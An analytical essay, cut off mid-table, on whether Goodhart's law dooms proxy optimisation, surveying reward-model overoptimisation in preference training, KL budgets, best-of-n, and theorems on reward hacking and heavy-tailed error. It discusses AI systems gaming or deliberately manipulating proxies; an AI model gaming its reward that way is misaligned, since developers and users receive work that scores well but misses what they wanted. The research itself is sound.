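# Does Goodhart's law make optimising a proxy hopeless, or only limit how far it can go?

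## What does it mean for a proxy to fail?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to schools, universities and hospitals, among other things. It matters in AI safety because developers train AI systems to score well on some measurable quantity, which is rarely what they actually want. Some researchers conclude that such training must go wrong if developers push it hard enough. Others think the damage is a matter of degree and that developers can limit it.

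Suppose a head teacher wants pupils to understand mathematics. Understanding is the true objective, meaning what the person in charge wants, and like most true objectives it cannot be measured directly. The head therefore asks teachers to raise exam marks. Marks are the proxy, a measurable stand-in that people optimise in place of the true objective. How hard the head pushes for higher marks is the optimisation pressure. At first marks and understanding rise together, because practising for an exam teaches some mathematics. If the pressure increases, teachers may drop every topic outside the exam and drill pupils on old papers, and marks can then keep rising when understanding does not.

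### Origin and wordings of the law

In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one way of measuring the total money in an economy) whose past relation to national income had looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his 1975 paper, Goodhart called Britain's experience with the policy it adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

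At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed "Goodhart's Law", which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law therefore began as a rule of thumb, and anyone who wants to conclude from it that optimising a proxy is hopeless needs a separate argument.

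Two decades later, Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), reworded this into the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's and Strathern's formulations both describe the failure of a measure, without specifying how large the failure is or what happens to the goal. If every teacher in the school drills for the exam, the marks may no longer separate the pupils who understand from those who don't, yet the whole class may know more mathematics than last year's did. Much of the disagreement about proxies in AI comes from confusing the failure of a measure with a failure to advance the goal.

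### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimisation. They distinguish four ways this can happen.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a large favourable error. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly.
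- *Extremal*: optimisation pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the proxy to track the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so that the usual relation between its readings and wind damage no longer holds there.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the system, and the intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative. A teacher who alters the marks raises them without teaching anybody anything.
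- *Adversarial*: a second agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and there were more cobras in the end than at the start.

Some of these mechanisms are easier for a designer to guard against than others. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because someone who knows roughly how large the error is can discount high scores accordingly. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up and data from ordinary conditions may give no warning.

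*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an example of causal failure in language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Adversarial failure would involve a model deliberately manipulating the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might stop holding for models that could, a warning that matters more for present systems than it did for theirs.

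### Five outcomes

Knowing the mechanism by which a proxy fails does not settle how much harm follows. In the simplest regressional case, the proxy is the true score plus independent noise. If the true score and the noise both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and equal spread, the expected true score is half the proxy score, however high the proxy score goes. An answer with a proxy score of 2 has a true score of 1 on average, and one with a proxy score of 10 has a true score of 5. The gap between the two scores grows without limit, but selecting harder on the proxy still always raises the expected true score.

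The result can reverse if the error has a different distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of goal and error. They find only a very weak form of the law when the error is normally distributed. When extreme errors are common enough, relative to extreme values of the goal, they find a strong form: among the top-scoring cases, a higher proxy score goes with a lower true score.

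"Failure" can thus name quite different events. Five of them need separate names. "Start" means the true score before any optimisation against the proxy.

1. Lag: the true score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy.
2. Plateau: the true score levels off while the proxy continues to rise.
3. Partial reversal: the true score passes a peak and declines, but stays above its start.
4. Net loss: the true score falls below its start, so that leaving the system alone would have been better.
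5. Irreversible harm: the damage remains even after the designer withdraws the proxy or corrects it.

The turning point is the amount of pressure at which the true score is highest. Overoptimisation is the stage beyond it, where the proxy score still rises while the true score falls. Lag involves no turning point. Irreversible harm differs from the other four because it concerns what a designer can do afterwards, and it cannot be seen on a plot of scores against pressure.

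Regressional error creates some gap between a proxy and its goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant are right that this is unavoidable for any inexact measure. If failure means only that the goal improves less than the proxy, then every proxy fails, but that is not very alarming. The coach's height rule isn't hopeless just because the tallest recruits are less exceptional in ability than in height. The claim that every proxy fails becomes serious when failure means net loss or irreversible harm, but imperfect correlation alone is not enough to support that claim.

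Two people can agree on every fact about a proxy and still describe it in opposite terms, as an invented example shows. Suppose the proxy score *s* starts at zero and the true score is *s* − *s*²/20. At *s* = 1 the true score is 0.95, so early data would make the proxy look almost perfect. The true score peaks at 5 when *s* reaches 10, then falls to 3.75 at *s* = 15, a partial reversal. At *s* = 20 the whole gain is gone, and at *s* = 30 the true score is −15. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal category covers cases like this, where a simple approximation works near the observed range and breaks down outside it. The proxy is useful to a designer who stops at 10 but harmful to one who can't stop before 30.

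On the pessimistic reading, any proxy fails if someone optimises it hard enough. To justify the word "hopeless", people who hold this view must expect net loss or irreversible harm at a level of pressure that AI systems will actually reach. On the bounded reading, Goodhart effects limit what a proxy can deliver, by an amount that varies and that designers can reduce. People who hold this view can accept that enough optimisation eventually makes outcomes worse. But at the pressures developers use, they expect progress on the true goal to lag behind the proxy, level off or, at worst, partly reverse, with enough warning to stop optimising or repair the proxy.

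The two readings differ over which outcome to expect and when to expect it. Evidence that a proxy improved a system over a modest range does not refute the pessimistic reading, which is about optimisation pushed further. Nor does a proof that the true score eventually falls as pressure increases without limit refute the bounded reading, if no developer needs to go near that limit. The possibility of irreversible harm matters to both readings, because a plan to correct proxies as they fail works only if somebody can still correct them.

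### Preference training

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers turned to it because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone, are hard to define explicitly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure, which begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. This model's behaviour before any optimisation against the proxy is the base policy ("policy" is the usual word for how a system chooses its outputs).

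Developers then collect comparisons by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. This is easier than writing an ideal answer or grading one out of ten.

Next comes the reward model, a network that developers train to predict these judgements. It assigns each answer a single number. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the difference between two answers' scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers the first:

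$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the collected comparisons as closely as possible. The network can then score answers that no person has seen.

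Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model's score is the proxy here, and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective", prone to overoptimisation unless developers restrain the process. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Training maximises

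$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the first term is the average reward-model score, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between them. The developer chooses β. A large value keeps the model close to where it began, and a small one lets it travel far for a little extra score. The penalty does not repair any error in the reward model. It only makes the distant regions, where nobody has checked the scores against human judgement, more expensive to reach.

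The score can differ from what the developer wants in two ways. The reward model may mispredict human judgements, and the people who gave those judgements may have preferred an answer that is persuasive but wrong. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI acknowledges the second problem but sets it aside to analyse the first. An experiment that treats human preference as the true objective can miss errors that people and the reward model both make.

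Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a newer one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for domains where developers can check the result. He credits preference training largely with changes in style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Proxies for these qualities are also the hardest to check.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

To say where a proxy turns harmful, researchers need a scale for pressure. The number of training steps won't do, since one step can be large or small depending on the settings. They commonly use the same KL divergence that appears in the penalty:

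$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \, \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For each answer *y*, the logarithm measures how much more likely the optimised system is to give that answer than the base policy was, and the sum averages this over the answers the optimised system gives. An unchanged system has a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a developer discards every answer outside a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the base policy's answer falls in that set. Keeping only the top tenth of answers therefore gives a divergence of −log 0.1, or about 2.3 nats.

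Best-of-*n* sampling gives an especially clean case. A developer draws *n* answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, with no further training. Provided that no two answers tie, the divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result follows from the answers' ranks alone. If *u* is the share of base-policy answers that score below a given answer, then *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 before selection. The best of *n* draws has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is also its likelihood ratio to the base policy. The divergence is the average of log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u* under that density, and the average of log *u* is −1/*n*. The proxy's units do not appear in the calculation, so the formula holds whether the proxy is good or useless.

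| Answers drawn (*n*) | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The distance from the original model grows only logarithmically with *n*, so best-of-*n* suits small amounts of optimisation pressure. The benefits need not be small. OpenAI's WebGPT answered questions by browsing the web, and picking the best of 64 answers worked better than training the model by reinforcement learning. Developers use reinforcement learning to go further, and in OpenAI's summarisation work it typically reached about 10 nats before the true score began to fall.

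Researchers also need the true score at each level of pressure, and best-of-*n* makes this cheap where they can measure the true objective at all. They draw one pool of *N* answers, rank them by proxy score from worst to best, and consider every possible group of *n* at once. The answer at rank *k* wins in every group whose other members all rank below it, which gives it a weight of

$$\binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

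The weighted average of the true scores estimates the true score that best-of-*n* would achieve, and the same pool can be used for every *n* up to *N*. Plotting these averages against the divergence shows any lag, plateau, reversal or net loss.

However, the same divergence can have different effects under different methods. OpenAI found that, for small budgets, best-of-*n* achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning does. A turning point in nats therefore depends on the method as well as the proxy, and a figure measured with one method can't be assumed to hold for the other.

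## Why do some researchers expect every proxy to fail under strong optimisation?

The best-known informal argument that every proxy fails under strong optimisation is in *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Other researchers have proved theorems that appear to support it, although most of these establish something milder than net loss.

### Approximate targets and "True Names"

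Wentworth starts from a plan he considers obvious and bad. People label outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI system to bring about the outcomes labelled good. Preference training is one version of this plan. He argues against it in five steps.

1. The target is wrong in two ways. People sometimes label a bad outcome good because it looks good. The system may also learn a goal that fits the labels in training and departs from them elsewhere, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced people who use condoms.
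2. Under ordinary conditions neither flaw does much damage, since most things that look good to people are good.
3. Strong optimisation seeks out the exceptions. In a story about a Soviet nail factory, planners rewarded the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight and got lumps of steel.
4. Powerful AI systems will optimise much harder than any factory manager.
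5. A target that is roughly right today will therefore break, and developers need a formulation that holds up however hard a system optimises it.

Wentworth calls such a formulation a "True Name", and his main example comes from secure electronics. Engineers worry that a device leaks secrets by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside. But correlation only captures straight-line relationships. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio emits its square, the correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives a 0 knows the internal signal is also 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the form of their relationship, and here it is about 0.92 bits. If the engineers design for zero mutual information instead, no analysis of the radio signal alone will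 recover the secret.

Readers of the essay pointed out that a radio signal can have no mutual information with a secret and still help reveal it. If the device's power draw carries a random bit, and the radio emits a 1 exactly when that bit differs from the secret bit, the radio signal reveals nothing by itself, but an adversary who also measures the power draw can work out the secret. So even a True Name is reliable only in the situation its user had in mind.

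Wentworth does not claim that every proxy must fail, and one heading in *Why Agent Foundations?* is "Goodhart Is Not Inevitable". He also concedes that markets and reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before economists had a theory of either, so people might stumble on a way to align AI. He worries that they wouldn't know whether they had, because the failures he describes look fine at first. He is pessimistic about the proxies that developers have now, mostly because of the third step. The nail story shows that strong optimisation can ruin a proxy, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

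### When a proxy is close everywhere

In the comments on the essay, TLW objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample, and that no real device would have exactly zero. This would be a serious problem if True Names had to be exact, but Wentworth replied that they don't, because "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation".

His argument is short. Let *u* be the true utility of an outcome (a number for how good it is) and *u*′ the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any outcome. Let *x*\* be the outcome with the highest true utility and *x*′ the one with the highest proxy score. Then

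$$u(x') \ge u'(x') - \varepsilon \ge u'(x^*) - \varepsilon$$

$$u'(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first line holds because the proxy is within ε of the true value at *x*′ and *x*′ has the highest proxy score. The second holds because the proxy is also within ε at *x*\*. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value. No smaller bound holds in general. If ε is 1, outcomes worth 10 and 8 can both have a proxy score of 9, and a system that picks the one worth 8 loses 2.

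The proof doesn't depend on how hard the system searches. The same reasoning works with the starting point in place of *x*\*. As long as the proxy score is no lower than it was at the start, the true utility is at most 2ε lower than it was at the start. A proxy that is close to the true utility everywhere therefore rules out any large net loss, however hard the system optimises it.

A proxy can be accurate for almost every outcome and still fail under strong optimisation, because one large overestimate is enough. Suppose there are a million outcomes with true utilities between 0 and 10, and the proxy is off by 0.01 on all of them except one worthless outcome, which it overrates by 1,000. The average error is only about 0.011, and a random check of a thousand outcomes has a 0.1% chance of including the bad one. But a system that maximises the proxy will always pick that outcome, because it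 has the highest score.

Developers are in a similar position with a reward model. They can measure its error on answers like those in their data, but to apply Wentworth's bound they need to know the largest error on any answer that optimisation might reach. The dispute is therefore about how well a proxy generalises. Pessimists expect a learned proxy to be badly wrong on some answers unlike its training data, and expect a strong optimiser to find them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund and colleagues examine how much information a fixed proxy would need to be safe.

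A proxy also doesn't have to stay close to the goal everywhere to work under strong optimisation. In the earlier example, where the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, the error has no upper limit, yet harder selection still raises the expected true score.

### Proxies that leave something out

A large error does harm only when it makes a bad outcome look good. *All I know is Goodhart* considers a designer who knows that a proxy is inaccurate but not in which direction, so every possible error is as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel in expectation, so the designer's best choice is still to maximise the proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth also looks for the particular conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm. Researchers who expect every proxy to fail therefore need a reason to expect errors that make bad outcomes look good.

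One reason is competition for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world. More of each is better, but they all draw on limited resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises that proxy.

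If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy covers, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result "may not even be suboptimal", because an omitted attribute may matter little or its floor may be harmless.

Their main theorem shows that the outcome can be much worse. For any chosen level of utility, the robot eventually drives true utility down to that level or below if two further conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor, and how low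 depends on the chosen level.

The proof starts with the set of feasible states whose utility is at least *u*. Because this set is compact, some state in it has the set's highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the score by slightly reducing an attribute the proxy omits and increasing one it covers. The highest proxy scores overall must therefore belong to states outside the set, where utility is below *u*.

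A constructed example shows how much depends on the floor. Three goods, *a*, *b* and *c*, share a budget of 12 units, and the true value is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*. The starting allocation is (1, 1, 4), with 6 units unspent and a true value of 4. The proxy counts only *a* and *b*. As in part of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, the robot is assumed to be efficient, meaning that it gives up *c* only in exchange for more *a* or *b*. It uses the 6 unspent units first and reaches (4, 4, 4), which happens to be the best possible allocation. Any further gain in the proxy requires reducing *c*.

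| Allocation (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Proxy, √*a* + √*b* | True value with square roots | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 4), 6 unspent | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 | 3.91 |
| (5.9, 5.9, 0.2) | 4.86 | 5.31 | 1.94 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 | no lower limit |

With square roots, the reversal is only partial. The true value peaks at 6 and ends at about 4.9, still above where it started. The omitted good falls to its floor, as the first result requires, but having none of it lowers the true value by only a limited amount.

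The last column replaces each square root with a natural logarithm, which suits goods that people cannot do without, such as food. The robot's path is the same, since *a* and *b* still rise together. The true value now falls below its start when *c* drops to about 0.11 units, less than 1% of the budget, and then keeps falling without limit, whereas with square roots the same omission only partly reversed the gain. If something physically kept *c* from going below 0.001 units, the fall would stop at about −3.3.

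The starting point also matters. If the robot begins at (3, 3, 3) with 3 units unspent, the true value under square roots is already 5.2, so ending at 4.9 is a net loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly describe a hypothetical recommendation system that starts with high content diversity and community well-being, two of its four valued attributes (the others are ad revenue and engagement quality). Whichever two attributes they put in the proxy, utility eventually falls below its starting level. People already look after many of the things they value, so they have a lot to lose from an optimiser that ignores those things.

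The early gain in the constructed example is also predictable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in utility per unit of resources spent on it. They prove that optimising a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes raises true utility, provided that the robot is efficient and stays close to the start. At (1, 1, 4) the sensitivities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, so *a* and *b* were the right goods to include in the proxy. At (4, 4, 4), where true utility starts to fall, all three sensitivities are 1/4 and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see this as a reason to keep revising the proxy as conditions change.

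### Proxies that can never mislead

The omitted-goods theorem covers one kind of flaw. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask more generally when a designer can be certain that raising a proxy will never lower the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

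Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because among the eight sets of rooms the robot could clean, it never ranks a less valuable set above a more valuable one.

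This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.1, and otherwise cleans nothing, has an expected proxy score of 0.1 and an expected true reward of 0.1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy score, 0, but a higher true reward, 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. When two such sums use weights that point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds among only the policies that come within any fixed distance of the best proxy score. Useful unhackable proxies do exist, though, when the system chooses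 from a finite list of policies.

This theorem doesn't imply any of the five outcomes. It shows that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not that the disagreement is large or that optimisation would move from the better policy to the worse one. Suppose the cleaning robot starts by doing nothing, and a developer trains it on the proxy for the attic and bedroom. If it ends up cleaning both rooms every time, the true reward rises from 0 to 2 out of a possible 3, so optimising the proxy has worked fairly well even though the proxy is hackable.

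Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts even harmless disagreements, such as one over a policy that would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Yet they conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion holds only if "safely" means with certainty in advance. In experiments they cite, Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

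The later paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests how a result could limit the size of ranking reversals, rather than only prove that they exist. It recovers the theorem by a different route and repairs a gap in the finite case, where the result fails if the policies differ along only a single line. It mainly covers world models, which are learned simulators in which an agent plans. An imperfect simulator also nearly always ranks some policies in the wrong order. But suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 1%, and a designer can tolerate reversals of up to 1 unit of total reward. Then no larger reversal is possible if the agent plans over an effective horizon of 11 steps or fewer. If the error is 0.01%, the safe horizon is 101 steps. The errors here are in the simulator rather than the reward,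 but the case shows that the size of reversals can be usefully limited even when some reversal always exists.

### Neglect of what nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model in which employees shift effort towards whatever their employer measures. An AI agent divides limited effort among several qualities, such as accuracy, tone and brevity, with diminishing returns to each. An evaluator measures only some of them. The agent's behaviour gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the designer's true objective. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less than the ideal amount of effort into the unmeasured qualities, so its work achieves less of the true objective than it could. They call this a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug.

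The shortfall can be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator measures only one of them, at its correct weight. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, and loses about 5% of the ideal value. If it spends no effort on the unmeasured quality, it loses about 29%.

More importantly, Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal one, whereas the five outcomes describe how it changes from its starting point as training proceeds. An agent can neglect unmeasured qualities and still be much better than the base policy. Their theorem would imply a net loss only if the agent had divided its effort ideally before training, and no developer starts with such an agent.

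Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that reward hacking gets worse without bound as agents gain tools. Each new tool can interact with all the existing ones, so the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than that, the measured share of qualities shrinks towards zero. This follows from their assumptions, but their conclusion also requires the loss to grow as the measured share shrinks, which their earlier theorem doesn't establish. In their own model, there is no distortion when nothing is measured, because every quality keeps its correct relative weight. Extending the square-root example from two qualities to 101, with one still measured, cuts the loss from about 5% to about 0.5%.

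They also argue that a single overall score cannot solve the problem, because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But in their model, the designer's true objective is itself a single number, and an agent that maximised it would reach the ideal. A single score does damage when its weights are wrong. This matters for preference training, where the reward model produces one number.

### Replies from sceptics

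One common reply is that the theorems treat the things we value as separate, when in practice they often go together. A hospital can hardly reduce deaths for long without clean wards and trained staff, even if its target mentions neither. Wang and Huang accept a version of this point, that the distortion shrinks but does not vanish if effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

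In the three-goods example, a small link of this kind turns an unbounded loss into a modest, partial reversal of the gains. Suppose that every unit of *a* or *b* also produces a tenth of a unit of *c*. The robot still ends by putting all 12 units into *a* and *b*, but this now yields 1.2 units of *c*. Under logarithms, the true value starts at 1.4, peaks at 4.4 and ends at about 3.8.

The link has to be one that the optimiser cannot break. Suppose past managers always split their spending equally among the three goods. In their records *a*, *b* and *c* are perfectly correlated, so a proxy based on *a* and *b* looks flawless. But a robot that can spend on each good separately will drive *c* to zero. Correlation in past data is therefore little reassurance unless something in the world makes the goods rise together. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines reward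 hacking as a case of this problem, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In the paper's driving example, a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than typical human driving does.

The reply that valued things are correlated is strongest where the links between them are physical and hard to avoid. It weakens as systems find more ways to get one valued thing without the others.

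The AI researcher Alex Turner offers a different reply in a 2022 dialogue with an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Turner's brother cares about him, presumably imperfectly. If imperfect values always turn disastrous under enough optimisation, then a superintelligent version of his brother would create a future that Turner finds worthless. Turner thinks this is plainly false, so he concludes that the argument proves too much.

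Turner takes the underlying statistical problem seriously. Suppose someone must choose between a book worth 10 and many widgets worth 1 each, using noisy estimates with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for the widgets. Any one widget has only about a 1% chance of being rated above 10, but with 100 widgets there is about a 70% chance that at least one will be. A person who rated a trillion plans and took the top one would be misled by overestimates in the same way. But Turner argues that someone who cares about his brother, and knows about this problem, won't choose plans that way.

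Turner's imagined opponent answers that evolution built care for relatives into human brains over many generations, and that an AI system won't have this built in. This is a fair objection to any claim that AI systems will care about people by default. But it doesn't support the claim that every imperfection grows into a disaster, because on Turner's account human care is imperfect and survives. His evidence is also weak, because it comes from introspection about how people would behave with far more power than anyone has had. He now considers the presentation somewhat confused.

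The three-goods example suggests that both sides can seem right because "imperfect" covers both undervaluing something and ignoring it. Suppose the robot gives *c* one-tenth of its proper weight and maximises ln *a* + ln *b* + 0.1 ln *c*. It settles at about (5.7, 5.7, 0.6), with a true value of 2.9, roughly twice the starting value. If it gives *c* half its proper weight, the true value is 4.0, close to the best possible 4.2. The loss becomes unbounded only when the weight is exactly zero. Turner's brother presumably undervalues some of the things Turner cares about rather than giving them no weight.

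A small weight on *c* protects it only because the robot's objective has diminishing returns, which make each unit of *c* more valuable as *c* becomes scarce. If the robot maximised *a* + *b* + *c*/2, it would always gain by trading *c* for more *a* or *b*, and *c* would go to zero even though the proxy includes it.

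## How does the answer depend on the kind of error in the proxy?

The robot in the last example went wrong because its proxy gave too little weight to something people value. A proxy can also give everything its proper weight and still contain errors. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, model a proxy of this kind as

$$U = V + X$$

where *V* is the true value of an option, *X* is the error and *U* is the proxy score. They assume that *X* is independent of *V*, so good options are no easier or harder to judge than bad ones. Optimisation in this model means keeping only the options that score above some threshold, and a higher threshold means more pressure. Thomas and Kwa ask what happens to the average *V* of the surviving options as the threshold rises. They find that it depends mostly on how common extreme errors are.

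### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the chance of a value beyond some high threshold. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve $e^{-cx}$, however small *c* is, and light otherwise. The normal distribution has a light tail. A draw at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. A power law in which the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³ has a heavy tail. A draw that exceeds 4 has a 51% chance of exceeding 5, and one that exceeds 100 has a 97% chance of exceeding 101.

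Suppose first that value and error are both normal with mean zero, and that *V* has variance 1 and *X* has variance 4. The expected value at a given score *u* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U,V)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)} = \frac{u}{5}$$

A score of 10 therefore predicts a true value of 2, and the other 8 is error. As in the earlier case of equal spreads, harder selection always helps.

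A score of 10 is most likely to come from a value of 2 and an error of 8. The logarithm of the probability density falls by *v*²/2 for a value of *v* and by *x*²/8 for an error of *x*. With this split the total fall is 10, the smallest possible, compared with 12.5 if the whole score came from error and 50 if it all came from value. Each further unit of value or error lowers the density by a larger factor than the last, so high scores come from a mixture of the two.

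When value and error both have heavy tails, a very high proxy score comes almost entirely from one or the other, because a mixture of the two is less probable. Thomas and Kwa give the example of densities proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$. Reaching a score of 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5 lowers the log-density by about 4.5, but reaching it with 10 from one and 0 from the other lowers it by only 3.2. The high score comes from whichever has the heavier tail. If that is the error, the top-scoring options are ordinary ones that the proxy has greatly overrated.

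*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up, proves two limits for independent *V* and *X*.

- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, and *V* has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average *V* of the surviving options grows without limit as the threshold rises.
- If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and the tail of *V* is lighter by more than a linear factor, the average *V* returns to what it was before any selection.

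Thomas and Kwa call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", a name that suggests a worse result than the theorem proves. Independent error can eliminate all the gains from optimisation, but it can't make the selected options worse on average than options picked at random. For any fixed error *x*, an option passes the threshold *t* only if *V* is at least *t* − *x*, and removing the lowest values of *V* can't lower its average.

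A constructed example shows how the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome. In a large set of options, half have a true value of 1 (good) and half have a true value of 0 (worthless). The table shows the share of good options among those that pass each threshold, for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and an error that follows the 1/*x*³ power law above 1.

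| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

At a threshold of 2, the power-law error looks the best of the three, so a designer who tested only mild selection would have no warning of what happens under stronger selection.

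Thomas and Kwa apply the model to a plan for getting AI systems to do alignment research, in which people rate many proposals and keep the best. If the model holds and the quality of proposals is light-tailed, the raters' errors must be light-tailed too. Otherwise, very strong selection will produce proposals no better than random ones.

### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, apply the same model to the options in the top fraction α by proxy score. They calculate the correlation between score and goal among these options as α shrinks. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation falls to zero and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative. Most of their results assume that goal and error are independent.

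| True goal | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Fades to zero very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Zero beyond some threshold | Levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to its start |
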